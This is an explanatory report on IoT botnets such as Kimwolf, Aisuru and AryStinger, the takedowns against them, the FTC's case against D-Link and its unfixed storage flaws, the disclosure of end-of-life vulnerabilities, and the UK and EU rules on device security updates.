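Kimwolf grew out of, or alongside, a botnet called Aisuru that infected routers, cameras and recorders. In May 2025, Aisuru hit *Krebs on Security* with 6.3 terabits of traffic per second, ten times as much as Mirai had sent in 2016. By October its attacks had reached nearly 30 terabits per second, and most of that traffic came from devices on American home connections.

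Later that month, Krebs on Security reported that Aisuru's operators had begun renting out hundreds of thousands of devices to proxy services. Renting them out drew less attention than attacking websites and brought in steadier income. Some of the demand came from companies collecting web pages for AI projects, because visitors who appear to be on home internet connections are harder to block.

Researchers disagree about whether the same group ran Kimwolf and Aisuru. Unit 42, the research team at security firm Palo Alto Networks, treats them as two programs from the same operators, Aisuru for Linux devices and Kimwolf for Android. Krebs at first attributed some of Kimwolf's early attacks to Aisuru, but after reading a report by the Chinese security firm XLab, he concluded that different groups probably ran the two.

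### How Kimwolf got behind the home router

Kimwolf used a proxy already in the home to reach devices that home routers shield from the internet. Krebs on Security described the method in January 2026, drawing on the work of Benjamin Brundage, a student and founder of the security firm Synthient.

1. Someone in the home has a device running residential proxy software. It might be a phone with a free game that includes the software, or a TV box that came with it.
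2. The attacker rents access to that device from the proxy service, like any other customer. The router lets the traffic through because the proxy device opened the connection from inside.
3. The proxy service should refuse requests for other devices on the home network. Many services checked for this, but attackers could disguise a local address so that the check missed it.
4. The attacker looks for a device with an open debugging service and uses it to install Kimwolf.

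The debugging service is Android Debug Bridge, which engineers use to set up and test devices in the factory. It can install software and change almost anything on the device, so manufacturers should switch it off before sale. Brundage bought several of the TV boxes that appeared most often in the botnet and found the service switched on in nearly all of them. It accepted commands from anyone on the network without a password.

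Sometimes the same box ran the proxy and was infected through it. In other homes, the proxy ran on a visitor's phone. Krebs gives the example of a guest who joins the Wi-Fi for a few days, during which the host's TV box and digital photo frame become infected.

Most of the proxies that Kimwolf used belonged to IPIDEA, a Chinese company that was then the largest residential proxy service. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* found that 67% of the Android devices in IPIDEA's network would accept debugging commands without a password. Kimwolf usually infected a vulnerable device within minutes after it joined the network. Synthient says IPIDEA was not involved with Kimwolf's operators.

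Some of the infected devices were outside homes. The security firm Infoblox found that nearly a quarter of its business customers had a device that looked up a Kimwolf-related address, as Krebs on Security reported on January 20. A lookup alone doesn't prove an infection, but office networks often also include TV boxes and guests' phones.

### How many devices it had

Synthient put the total at over two million devices, with the largest numbers in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. About two thirds were Android TV boxes. After taking over one of the botnet's control domains, XLab reported a similar figure of 1.8 million in *Kimwolf Exposed*.

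XLab had seen 2.7 million different IP addresses contact the botnet, but warned that this did not mean 2.7 million devices, because home IP addresses change. Synthient, for example, saw about 12 million addresses a week for roughly two million devices, or about six per device.

Counts can also be too low. People switch their TV boxes off at night and when they go on holiday, and the boxes are spread across many time zones, so a count at any one moment misses many of them. The US government gives a more cautious figure of over a million devices in its charges against Kimwolf's alleged operator, according to Alaska Native News (2026). All of these estimates are well above the 600,000 that Mirai briefly reached.

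### Takedowns, seizures and an arrest

In December 2025, takedowns cut Kimwolf off from its control servers twice. After one of them, Brundage saw the botnet grow from almost nothing to two million infected systems in a couple of days by spreading through IPIDEA's proxies again. The number of devices may have been smaller if that figure counted addresses, but the recovery was still very fast.

Brundage had warned IPIDEA and ten other proxy companies about the weakness on December 17. IPIDEA blocked access to home networks on December 28. This closed Kimwolf's main route to new victims but didn't remove the malware from devices it had already infected. In late January, it was still on millions of them.

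The operators used that time to prepare for the next takedown. On February 3, Unit 42 found a new version of Kimwolf that looked up its control servers through Ethereum, a public blockchain. Police can order a company to hand over an ordinary domain name, but no company controls records on a blockchain. If the Ethereum lookup failed, the malware tried an address on Tor, a network that hides a server's location.

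On March 19, 2026, the US, Canada and Germany acted against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. US investigators seized domains and virtual servers, while Canadian and German police targeted the botnets' operators. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts the four botnets' total at over three million devices. Kimwolf had sent about 25,000 attack commands, compared with more than 200,000 from Aisuru and more than 90,000 from JackSkid, which suggests that Kimwolf's operators relied more on renting out connections.

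Krebs on Security pointed out that the four botnets were competing for the same devices. Shutting down only one would have left more devices for the others, so it made sense to act against all four together.

In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. He faces charges in Canada and, in the US, one count of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. The US complaint also accuses him of ordering a "swatting" attack on Brundage, in which a caller reports a false emergency to send armed police to the target's home.

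Since then, most action has targeted the companies that profit from infected devices. Google (2026) had already disrupted IPIDEA in January, and in July it helped the FBI shut down NetNut.

In November Google took legal action against the domains and servers that controlled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Google concluded that the boxes' Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the malware itself and sold criminals access to its customers' devices. *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Zorz, 2026) describes the malware as a backdoor built into the firmware. People involved in the takedown expect it to also cut off access to over ten million other infected devices, including karaoke machines, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

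### Lost updates and unsafe products

The KV routers and the Kimwolf boxes were both used to relay traffic, but different measures would have protected them. The routers came from well-known companies that had once supported them. Longer support would have helped, as would replacing the routers when support ended.

Most of the boxes Kimwolf infected shipped with their debugging service open. Attackers didn't have to wait for someone to find a flaw, so a longer support period would have done little to protect these boxes. The manufacturer could have closed the service by changing one setting before shipping. An update could still change that setting, but the boxes sell under a huge number of obscure brand names, and it's often unclear who would send one.

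The boxes cost between $40 and $400, and large online retailers such as Amazon and Walmart sold them. Besides the price, many buyers were attracted by the sellers' promise of free access to subscription channels, so the people most likely to own a box were already using unofficial software.

Many of the boxes also came with proxy software installed, a problem that predates Kimwolf. In July 2025 Google sued the operators of Badbox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million uncertified Android devices, many of them infected before their owners opened the packaging.

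XCPE's boxes had something close to a working update channel, through which Videostrong could install programs remotely without the owner noticing. If Google is right, the company used it to deliver criminals' malware. A signature check wouldn't have stopped this, since it only confirms that software comes from the manufacturer.

### What a takedown achieves

| Action | What the attackers lost | What stayed the same |
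|---|---|---|
| FBI clean-up of KV, December 2023 | The malware on the routers | Routers without updates, unprotected after a restart |
| Takedowns of Kimwolf's control servers, December 2025 | Contact with infected devices | The malware, and the route into homes |
| IPIDEA's fix, December 2025 | Kimwolf's main route into homes | The malware, and the open debugging service |
| Seizures of March 2026 | Domains and servers of four botnets | The infected devices |
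| Google's action against XCPE, November 2026 | The manufacturer's control of the boxes | The backdoor in the firmware |

None of these actions made the devices safe. They mainly delayed the attackers, and the length of the delay depended on how easily the attackers could infect devices again. Kimwolf recovered in a couple of days while IPIDEA's network was open to it. JDY took up to 29 months to add about 850 devices, or about 30 a month if it grew steadily, though it may have recovered much sooner.

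IPIDEA's fix therefore probably did more lasting damage to Kimwolf than the takedowns before it. It also protected devices whose owners had never heard of the problem. But it worked only because so many infections came through one company's network. KV had no equivalent company, since its operators attacked routers directly over the internet.

Seizing control servers is still worthwhile because it stops attacks for a while, costs the operators money and can give the police evidence. But the devices stay infected, and Kimwolf's debugging service could let in a rival that uses another route. For XCPE, *Google takes down XCPE botnet of 1.3M Android TV boxes* (2026) says a factory reset doesn't help, because the malware reinstalls itself from a protected part of the device's storage.

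The lasting remedy is to get rid of the device, which happens slowly. If routers last six years on average, as in the earlier illustration, about 61% of those the FBI cleaned in December 2023 would still be in use three years later, unless their owners acted on the warning. The routers in the KV botnet were already old, so the real share may be lower.

Synthient recommends wiping or destroying infected TV boxes, and it runs a web page where people can check whether their home IP address has appeared in Kimwolf. The result can be wrong because these addresses move between households, which also made XLab's address count too high. The page can flag a clean network whose address belonged to an infected neighbour last week, or miss an infected box whose current address Synthient has not seen yet.

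## D-Link: a government lawsuit, and flaws it will not fix

A takedown doesn't repair the infected devices, and usually only the manufacturer can. In January 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the Taiwanese manufacturer D-Link for selling insecure routers and cameras. The case ended in 2019 with an order that made D-Link's US subsidiary improve its security work. But the order didn't stop the company from ending support for old products. In 2024 attackers began exploiting flaws that D-Link had refused to fix in its storage devices.

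### What the FTC alleged

The complaint, FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Corporation et al* (2017), describes four main failures:

- Some devices had fixed logins that anyone could look up. On some cameras the username and password were both "guest".
- Some had command injection flaws, which let an attacker hide commands in ordinary input and have the device run them.
- D-Link left the private key that it used to sign software on a public website for about six months.
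- Its phone app stored the owner's password as readable text.

D-Link used the signing key to show browsers and computer operating systems that its downloads were genuine, so its devices may not have checked for signatures made with that key. Anyone who found the key could still have passed off malware as D-Link's software.

The FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. Deception was easier to argue because D-Link had advertised its routers under headings such as "EASY TO SECURE". The FTC's commissioners voted 2–1 to sue.

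### What the court dismissed

In September 2017, Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed three of the six counts but allowed the FTC to rewrite and refile them. The *Order re Motion to Dismiss* gives his reasons.

| Count | Allegation | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair: D-Link failed to secure its devices | Dismissed | No example of a consumer who had been harmed |
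| 2 | Deceptive: a published policy against backdoors | Kept | Specific statements, with dates and reasons they were false |
| 3 | Deceptive: router brochures | Kept | As for count 2 |
| 4 | Deceptive: camera brochures and packaging | Dismissed | One brochure made no claim about digital security, and the packaging was undated |
| 5 | Deceptive: router setup screens | Dismissed | Undated |
| 6 | Deceptive: camera setup screens | Kept | As for count 2 |

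The camera brochure in count 4 had the word "SECURITY" at the bottom of each page. Because the product was a home security camera, Donato didn't think a reasonable buyer would read the word as a promise of protection against hackers.

Count 1 matters most for devices in general because it didn't depend on what D-Link had advertised. Donato rejected D-Link's arguments that the FTC had no authority over data security and that it had to publish standards before suing anyone. The count still failed because the FTC described what attackers could do without naming anyone who had lost money, private data or control of a camera. Donato called this "a mere possibility of injury at best" and contrasted it with a case against the hotel company Wyndham, in which thieves had run up more than $10.6 million in fraudulent charges.

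A botnet makes that kind of injury hard to show, because the owner of an infected router may lose nothing and the botnet's victims rarely know whose router was involved. The complaint mentioned press reports of D-Link devices in botnets but gave no examples.

Donato suggested that the FTC might have done better to link count 1 to the advertising. Each customer who paid for a device less secure than promised has lost a little, and many small losses can add up to a substantial injury. That argument would cover devices nobody has attacked yet. It would be harder to use against a company that sells unbranded cameras and promises nothing about security.

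### What the settlement required

In November 2018 Donato declined to decide the case without a trial, and the two sides settled the following July. The law firm WSGR lists the terms. D-Link has to run a software security program for 20 years, which includes:

- checking code before every release
- keeping a database of code that its products share, so that a flaw found in one model leads to the others
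- sending automatic updates to devices set up to receive them
- giving at least 60 days' notice before updates end, on its website and to owners who registered the device

In their tests, Tay and colleagues found that exploits worked on many models nobody had listed as affected. The shared-code database addresses this problem.

An outside assessor approved by the FTC must check D-Link's security program every two years for ten years. The Cause of Action Institute, which defended D-Link, said the company paid nothing and the order made no finding of liability. The institute also said D-Link already had the security program, while the FTC presented it as a change.

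The FTC had brought similar cases before. It acted against TRENDnet over faulty software that affected hundreds of home security cameras, according to the law firm Mintz (2017). In 2016 it settled with ASUS over router flaws that had put hundreds of thousands of customers' home networks at risk. The FTC's order requires ASUS to run a security program with independent audits for 20 years and to notify customers about updates. D-Link's order goes further by requiring automatic updates on devices that can take them, but its outside assessments last 10 years instead of 20.

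Each of these orders binds one company. D-Link's binds the Californian subsidiary that distributes its devices in the US. It doesn't bind the parent company in Taiwan, which designs the devices and develops their software, because both sides had agreed to drop the parent from the case. A subsidiary can pass requirements on to its parent, but the FTC would have to bring a new case to enforce them against the parent.

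The order required D-Link to send fixes to covered devices already in homes if they accepted automatic updates, and to send instructions to all other owners. Those owners still had to install the fixes by hand, which few do. The order did not help devices that had no fix available.

None of the terms WSGR lists sets a minimum support period. D-Link's *End-of-Life Policy* generally ends security patches three years after a product goes off sale. If routers last six years on average, as assumed earlier, about 61% of those sold on the last day of sale would still be in use when support ended.

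D-Link's *End of Support Notice* (2021), dated October 1, gave owners of the DNR-322L video recorder only 60 days' notice that support would end on November 30. The government's lawsuit was about routers and cameras, so the order may not have covered a recorder. Less than three years later, a report listed the DNR-322L among 20 models with a new flaw that D-Link would not fix.

### The storage flaws of 2024

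D-Link also sold network storage devices, small boxes of hard disks that people use for backups and shared files. In March 2024, a researcher using the name netsecfish reported that attackers could take over several old models.

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 26 | netsecfish told D-Link and published the details on GitHub, a code-sharing site |
| April 4 | D-Link published an advisory saying it would not fix the devices |
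| April 8 | Two security organisations, GreyNoise and Shadowserver, had detected attacks, and someone shared an exploit on a Russian crime forum |
| April 11 | CISA listed the flaws as exploited and gave federal agencies until May 2 to retire or replace the devices |

The GitHub date comes from Cyble's *Critical D-Link NAS vulnerability under active exploitation* (2024). If the date is right, D-Link had no time to respond before the details were public. More time would probably not have produced a fix. Greig reports in *Vulnerabilities in end-of-life D-Link devices are being exploited, CISA says* that the company said it was typically "unable" to repair such products because all development had ceased.

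The attack needed only one web request. The devices had an internal account called "messagebus" with an empty password. Linux systems often have internal accounts for background programs, and nobody is supposed to log in with them. GreyNoise (2024) explains that D-Link's software checked the password but not whether the account should be able to log in. A second flaw then let the attacker run any command.

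D-Link told owners to replace the devices. It suggested that US owners who kept them install the last available firmware, change the password often and encrypt their Wi-Fi, according to Help Net Security's *92,000+ internet-facing D-Link NAS devices accessible via “backdoor” account (CVE-2024-3273)* (2024). None of this stops the attack, because the last firmware still has the flaw and the attacker doesn't use the owner's account. Blocking access to the device from the internet does help.

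Owners could also have trouble finding out whether they were affected. The first reports named four models, but D-Link said all its old storage devices had the flaw. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Vulnerabilities in D-Link Products* (2024) listed 20 models.

The number of exposed devices was much lower than first reported. netsecfish counted over 92,000 on the internet, and Cyble counted 94,446. On April 9 GreyNoise corrected its figure from 92,000 to about 5,500, using data from Censys. Two days later, Censys' *D-Link NAS devices passwordless backdoor vulnerability CVE-2024-3273* (2024) put the total at just over 4,100. Censys thought the larger counts included devices that had not been properly identified. Greig still reported 92,000 after GreyNoise's correction.

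A second serious flaw in D-Link's storage devices became public later that year. Tom's Hardware put the number of devices at over 60,000, but that figure also came from a netsecfish search and may be too high. D-Link again declined to issue a patch.

D-Link lists its advisories on its *Security Announcement* page, where the March 2024 storage flaws are marked "Yes" in a column headed "Resolved". D-Link seems to mean that it has finished dealing with the report, but an owner could easily conclude that a fix exists.

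### The tag for unsupported products

The CVE Program's public record of the storage flaw, *CVE-2024-3273*, has the tag "unsupported-when-assigned". The tag means that when someone requested the CVE, the product was past end of life or the vendor no longer supported that version. A company that checks its equipment against CVE records can use the tag to tell which devices it should replace and which it should patch.

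The CVE Program's *Process for Assigning CVE IDs to End-of-Life (EOL) Products* (2020) doesn't require vendors to investigate or fix flaws in end-of-life products. Many large vendors issue CVEs for their own products, and they get the first chance to decide whether to issue one. If a vendor refuses, the researcher can turn to a "CNA of Last Resort", which can issue one instead.

On paper, then, Broadcom's refusal to assign a CVE to WPSplinter didn't have to be final, even though CERT/CC closed Kaiser's case.

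The tag misses many devices that can't be fixed. It describes the product's status on the day of the request, so it doesn't cover flaws reported during the support period but never repaired. Tay and colleagues found 109 models with such flaws. The tag also does little for households, because few people look up their router in a CVE database.

The US government's vulnerability database often adds extra analysis to its records, but it is not prioritising this for the flaw in 20 models that included the DNR-322L (NVD, *CVE-2024-7849*).

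### AryStinger: old flaws in old routers

Attackers can keep using a published flaw for as long as vulnerable devices stay online. On March 12, 2026, the Chinese security firm XLab noticed malware spreading through flaws disclosed in 2013 and 2016 (Paganini, 2026, *4,300+ Outdated Routers Hijacked in Stealthy Spy Infrastructure by AryStinger malware*). No antivirus program on VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many such programs, detected it.

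XLab named the malware AryStinger and found at least 4,300 infected routers. The Hacker News (2026) says the routers use Realtek chips that were current around 2012 to 2015. The operator uses the routers to scan for targets and relay traffic, much as Chinese state hackers used the JDY botnet. However, XLab has not linked AryStinger to any known group.

AryStinger's main targets are two D-Link models, the DIR-850L and DIR-818LW. Antipov (2026) reports in *Тысячи заражённых D-Link, сбои связи как маскировка реальной компрометации* that almost half of the infections were in South Korea and about a third in China. AryStinger can also change a router's DNS settings, which control where a web address leads, and send the household to fake websites. The owner may notice only what looks like an unreliable connection. A second version, for storage devices, had spread much less.

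D-Link may not be the only brand involved. VPNCentral's *AryStinger Botnet Hijacks 4,300+ Routers to Build Global Attack Proxy Network* notes that the CVE for the 2013 flaw describes Linksys routers. Either some of the hijacked routers are Linksys models, or D-Link's firmware contains the same faulty code and the CVE doesn't mention D-Link. Both are plausible, given how often brands share code.

D-Link published an end-of-life advisory for the DIR-850L in January 2022, also marked "Resolved". AryStinger appeared more than four years later. Antipov suggests installing the latest firmware as well as replacing old routers, so some infected devices may lack an available fix.

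### What to do with a flaw nobody will fix

Normally, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the vendor time to prepare an update before publishing. When the vendor says the product is end-of-life, there is no update to wait for, and the researcher has to decide what to publish and whom to tell.

**Publishing everything** lets other people check the claim, look for the same flaw in other brands and write network rules that block the attack. Owners may also take a working demonstration more seriously than a vague warning. Publicity is less likely than usual to force the vendor to act here, but it still might, since *Exploited & Unpatchable* found that vendors often quietly fix unsupported software.

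The main objection to publishing an exploit is that attackers can copy it, and the D-Link cases suggest they do so quickly. Security companies detected attacks on the storage devices within 13 days of the GitHub post and within four days of D-Link's advisory. Akamai, describing a Mirai campaign against retired D-Link routers, says attackers can easily add public exploits to their tools.

These cases probably overstate how quickly attackers usually exploit flaws, because security companies rarely write about flaws that attackers ignore. SecurityWeek also notes that some of the early scans may have come from researchers. Still, owners can't replace devices in two weeks. At a mean life of six years, ordinary replacement removes only about 0.6% of devices in 13 days. Even if a warning made people replace them ten times faster, about 94% would still be in use.

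The flaws also remain dangerous for years, as AryStinger's use of flaws from 2013 and 2016 shows. In *New Exploit Variation Against D-Link NAS Devices (CVE-2024-3273)*, Ullrich (2024) recorded two more waves of scanning for the storage flaw by late July.

**Publishing only a warning** means naming the affected models and explaining how to protect them, without giving the details of the attack. This works better for an end-of-life device than for a supported one, because the vendor won't release a fix that attackers could compare with the old firmware to find the flaw. They have to search the whole firmware image instead.

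How much protection this gives depends on the flaw. For the storage devices, knowing the account name and the faulty web page would have been enough to reconstruct the attack. AI is also making flaws faster to find, as Kaiser's discovery of WPSplinter in less than a week suggests. A warning has to be specific enough for owners to act on, but each added detail also helps attackers. The CVE record can also undo the researcher's caution. The record for the storage flaw links directly to netsecfish's exploit.

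**Telling network operators privately** reaches people who can protect many customers at once. An internet provider might block the port an attack uses, or contact customers who have the device. This is most promising for a router that the provider supplied and can manage remotely. It would have been less useful for the storage devices, because they were spread across many countries and the attack used ordinary web requests, which a provider can't block without cutting off owners who use the device remotely.

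Operators may also fail to act. Eleven weeks after Proximus received Kaiser's full report, its routers were still vulnerable. Sharing the details with more companies also increases the risk of a leak.

Staying silent is easiest to defend when few devices remain and the flaw is hard to find, because publishing it might lead to attacks that would otherwise never happen. But the researcher can't know whether someone else has already found the flaw. If attackers have it and the researcher stays silent, owners have no reason to replace the device and security companies don't know what to look for. Silence also lets people keep buying the device second-hand.

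For most end-of-life devices, it seems best for the researcher to start by warning the public and sending the details privately to operators and to the security companies that write blocking rules. The researcher can hold back the exploit until attacks begin, after which secrecy mainly keeps the details from defenders.

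## The United Kingdom's product security law

Since April 29, 2024, the UK has had basic security rules for everyone who sells new connected products to consumers there, whereas the FTC's orders against D-Link and ASUS each bind one company. A manufacturer can't give every device the same default password. It must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum period for which it will provide security updates. It doesn't have to make a product updatable or support it for any particular length of time.

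The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* contains the duties and penalties. The government set out the three rules a year later in *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), usually known as the PSTI Regulations.

### From thirteen guidelines to three rules

The rules began as voluntary advice. In 2018 the government published a code of practice with 13 guidelines for consumer devices. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into an industry standard, and the 2020 version, ETSI EN 303 645, has 13 matching sets of requirements. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), recounts this history and mentions a 2022 test for the consumer group Which?, in which ethical hackers broke into dozens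 of devices, including a smart doorbell, a television and a baby monitor.

The government then made the top three guidelines compulsory. A manufacturer can comply by following the matching parts of the ETSI standard. For software updates, the matching part is provision 5.3-13. The UK left the standard's 12 earlier provisions on updates voluntary, including those on having a secure way to install updates and checking that they are genuine.

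Since December 2025, a product with a valid security label from Japan's or Singapore's government scheme also counts as meeting all three rules.

### What the rules require

| Subject | What the manufacturer must do | What it doesn't have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Give each device a unique password, or have the user choose one | Protect every service with a password |
| Reporting flaws | Publish a contact, and when a person reporting a flaw will get an acknowledgement and progress updates | Fix the flaw |
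| Updates | Publish the minimum support period with an end date, and never shorten it | Build an installer, or offer a support period of any minimum length |

A unique password can't follow a simple pattern, such as "password1" and "password2", or be based on public information. The manufacturer can derive it from a serial number only by using accepted cryptography. The rule applies once a device leaves its factory state, so a device can ship with a standard password if the owner has to replace that password during setup.

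This rule is useful because it targets the kind of factory login that Mirai relied on. Xiongmai's fixed Telnet password would clearly have broken it. It is less clear that the rule covers the TV boxes in Kimwolf, whose debugging service had no password, because the Regulations restrict which passwords a manufacturer can use but don't plainly require it to use one.

Manufacturers must publish the support period free of charge, in English and in terms that people without technical knowledge can understand. When a manufacturer advertises a product for sale on its own website, it must display the period as prominently as the description of the product's main features. The manufacturer can extend the period later but can't shorten it. The UK rule would have helped owners of D-Link's DNR-322L recorder, who got 60 days' notice that support was ending, because they could have seen the date before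 they paid.

That date doesn't depend on when the product is bought, so late buyers get less support. For example, someone who buys a router at the end of 2026 with support until the end of 2028 gets two years. At the mean life of six years assumed earlier, about 72% of the routers sold then would still be in use when support ended.

### When a device can't be updated

The update rule covers only hardware and software "capable of receiving security updates". The manufacturer of a cheap sensor that can't install updates therefore doesn't have to publish a support period or warn buyers that no fix will ever come, even though such devices most need a warning.

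Many such devices come with a phone app. The rule covers the manufacturer's app if the app can receive updates, even when the device's firmware can't. A buyer might therefore see a support period of several years that applies only to the app.

Each product needs a statement of compliance that includes its support period. The Regulations contain no exception for products that can't be updated, and no guidance on what the manufacturer should write in that case.

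Even a device that can be updated may get little support. A manufacturer could comply by publishing a support period of one month. The rules also set no deadline for fixing a flaw during the support period. Tay and colleagues found that 109 supported models never got a fix, and an end date alone would not have helped their owners.

### Who has to comply

The Act defines a manufacturer as a company that makes a product, or has it made, and sells it under its own name. A company that puts its name on someone else's product also counts, so a company selling white-label cameras can't simply blame the unnamed factory that made them. An internet provider that puts its brand on a router would seem to count too. The factory isn't a "manufacturer" under the Act if it sells nothing under its own name, although it may be the only company able to write a fix.

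Importers and distributors, including shops, have duties of their own, such as acting when they learn that a product breaks the rules.

The manufacturer's statement of compliance must accompany the product. It identifies the product and the manufacturer, gives the support period that applied when the manufacturer first supplied the product, and declares that the manufacturer believes it has complied. The manufacturer writes the statement itself, with no outside test, and must keep a copy for ten years or the support period, whichever is longer. The government guidance *Regulations: consumer connectable product security* allows the statement to be digital.

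The rules leave out several kinds of product:

- desktop and laptop computers, and tablets that can't use a mobile network, unless they are designed only for children under 14
- medical devices, smart meters and electric vehicle charge points, with some conditions
- cars and other vehicles, since February 2025
- some products sold in Northern Ireland that EU law already covers
- used products, according to Global Compliance News' *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* (2025)

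The law doesn't cover second-hand sales, so people can go on selling old routers after support ends. Nor does it cover devices that were already in homes in April 2024. It did cover stock that was still unsold then, because the rules apply whenever a company supplies a new product, however long ago it was made. Manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that they might have to scrap some of this stock.

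The law is aimed at consumers, but it can cover products sold to businesses. According to *Call for views on enterprise connected device security*, the government is considering separate regulation for office equipment that the law doesn't cover, after respondents said voluntary advice wasn't enough.

### How ready manufacturers were

DSIT's researchers surveyed manufacturers between January and March 2024, just before the rules took effect. They had identified 394 companies, but only 33 took part. Some refused because they worried about admitting that they didn't comply.

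| Answer | Passwords | Contact for reporting flaws | Support period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already met for all products | 52% | 58% | 27% |
| Already met for some products | 12% | 0% | 6% |
| Planned, with or without a date | 21% | 42% | 60% |
| Not relevant to us | 18% | 3% | 21% |

*Share of the 33 manufacturers. A few gave other answers, and rounding affects the totals.*

The sample is too small to give a reliable compliance rate. Only nine of the 33 manufacturers already met the update rule for all products, and even if the sample had been random, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 44%. The sample probably over-represents better-prepared companies, since less prepared ones had a reason not to take part.

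The researchers also checked what 70 companies had published. They found a contact for reporting flaws at about a third of them, well below the 58% in the survey. For 34 of the 70, they couldn't tell whether the company had published a support period, and a buyer comparing products would have had the same trouble.

Manufacturers mostly found the rules easy to follow, except the one on support periods, which they found harder partly because of complex supply chains. For example, a brand would find it hard to promise five years of updates if its chip maker might stop maintaining the SDK after two.

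Even so, 88% thought they were likely to meet the update rule by the deadline. The survey can't show whether they did.

### Penalties, and how the regulator has used its powers

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the law. OPSS's *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024) lists its powers. The office can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it, and ignoring such an order is a crime. It can also ask a court to confiscate products.

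The Act lets OPSS fine a company without going to a criminal court. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so the 4% applies to companies with revenue above £250 million. OPSS can add up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues after the deadline for paying. Each fine has to be proportionate, and the company can appeal to a tribunal.

OPSS has been much gentler than these powers allow. In the year to March 2026, it assessed more than 100 products and checked over 200 manufacturers' policies for handling reports of flaws. It bought some products to test, including smart locks, plugs and thermostats. Where it found problems, it helped companies correct them. Its account of this work doesn't include how many products failed. DSIT's researchers had listed 1,024 connected products on sale and didn't claim the list was complete, so OPSS probably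 assessed less than a tenth of the market.

OPSS publishes the formal notices it serves. Its two lists covering April 2025 to March 2026 contain 20 actions, none of them under this law. Most concerned building materials, and the rest were mainly toys and baby products. One involved network equipment, an Ethernet cable that burned more easily than its seller had declared.

The law may still have had an effect, because a company may fix a problem after a letter from the regulator. But manufacturers have had little public evidence that ignoring the rules leads to penalties.

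Sellers based abroad are harder to fine, and 88% of the 416 brands in DSIT's study sold through online marketplaces. Removing listings may be a partial answer. In OPSS's other work, four of its 20 published actions were against sellers in China, and the marketplace removed the listing each time. Doing the same for an insecure camera would stop further sales, but people who had already bought one would still own it.

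### The 2026 review and Australia's version

The government must publish its first full review of the Regulations by April 2029. It began an interim review in 2026. TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026), a notice from a technology industry association, advertised an online meeting with officials on August 14. The IoT Security Foundation hosted the meeting and listed the topics as companies' dealings with the regulator, the costs of the rules, their effects on businesses and consumers, and how to respond to the EU's new law. The government doesn't appear to have published any conclusions.

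Australia has adopted almost the same three rules. They took effect on March 4, 2026, and also require a support period with an end date, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Security Standards for Smart Devices*. Unlike the UK, Australia excludes smartphones and exempts anything manufactured before the start date. Shops there can therefore sell old stock without a published support period, which spares manufacturers the waste they complained about in the UK but leaves buyers of that stock with less information.

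### Can a published date change what people buy?

The argument for disclosure is that buyers will choose products with longer support once they can compare the dates, and manufacturers will compete to offer it. Disclosure costs manufacturers little, and officials don't have to decide how long a light bulb or a router should last. The ban on shortening the period also makes the published date a commitment.

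For this to work, buyers have to see the date. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* quotes David Emm of the security firm Kaspersky, who worried that manufacturers could hide it on their websites. The rule about prominence makes that harder when a manufacturer advertises the product for sale on its own site, but it doesn't require shops or marketplaces, where many people choose what to buy, to display the date beside the price.

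Buyers also have to care about security updates. In research by the polling company YouGov for OPSS, people choosing where to shop online mainly considered price, convenience and reviews, and safety was usually secondary. The research covered product safety in general, but buyers are unlikely to rank security updates above the risk of fire or choking.

Even a careful, well-informed buyer has little reason to pay an extra £20 for longer support when insecure devices mostly harm other people, as those infected with Mirai did. Households that get their router from their internet provider don't make this choice.

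The law made only three of the 13 guidelines compulsory, as critics often point out, but that count isn't a very good measure of it, since the password rule alone deals with the weakness behind the original Mirai. The consumer group Which? wanted minimum support periods for different types of product, rules for online marketplaces, and a clear right for owners of insecure devices to claim a refund or replacement. These would do more for owners of unpatched devices than adding all ten remaining guidelines as disclosure requirements for manufacturers.

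The most useful change would be to require a way to install updates and a minimum support period, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act generally will. Until then, the UK could at least require manufacturers to state on the box when a device can't be updated.

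## The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act

The UK requires manufacturers to publish how long they will provide security updates. From December 11, 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), formally Regulation 2024/2847, will also require them to provide the updates, normally for at least five years. The Act covers almost any hardware or software that connects to a device or network. Its main duties don't apply to devices sold before that date, so manufacturers can leave most of today's routers and cameras unfixed.

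### What manufacturers must do about updates

The update duties are in Annex I, the Act's list of security requirements:

- The manufacturer must design the product so that security updates can fix its flaws. Where applicable, updates install automatically by default, and the owner can postpone them or turn them off.
- It must have a secure way to distribute updates.
- It must fix flaws "without delay", taking the risk into account.
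- It must send out finished security updates promptly and free of charge, with a message telling users what to do.

The Act doesn't prescribe a technology, but signed updates that the device checks, as in SUIT, are an obvious way to meet the second duty.

It doesn't define "without delay" in days either, so a manufacturer and a regulator could disagree about whether three months is acceptable. Never issuing a fix, as happened with 109 supported models in Tay and colleagues' tests, would be much harder to defend.

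Where technically feasible, manufacturers must deliver security updates separately from new features. This should make owners less wary of installing them.

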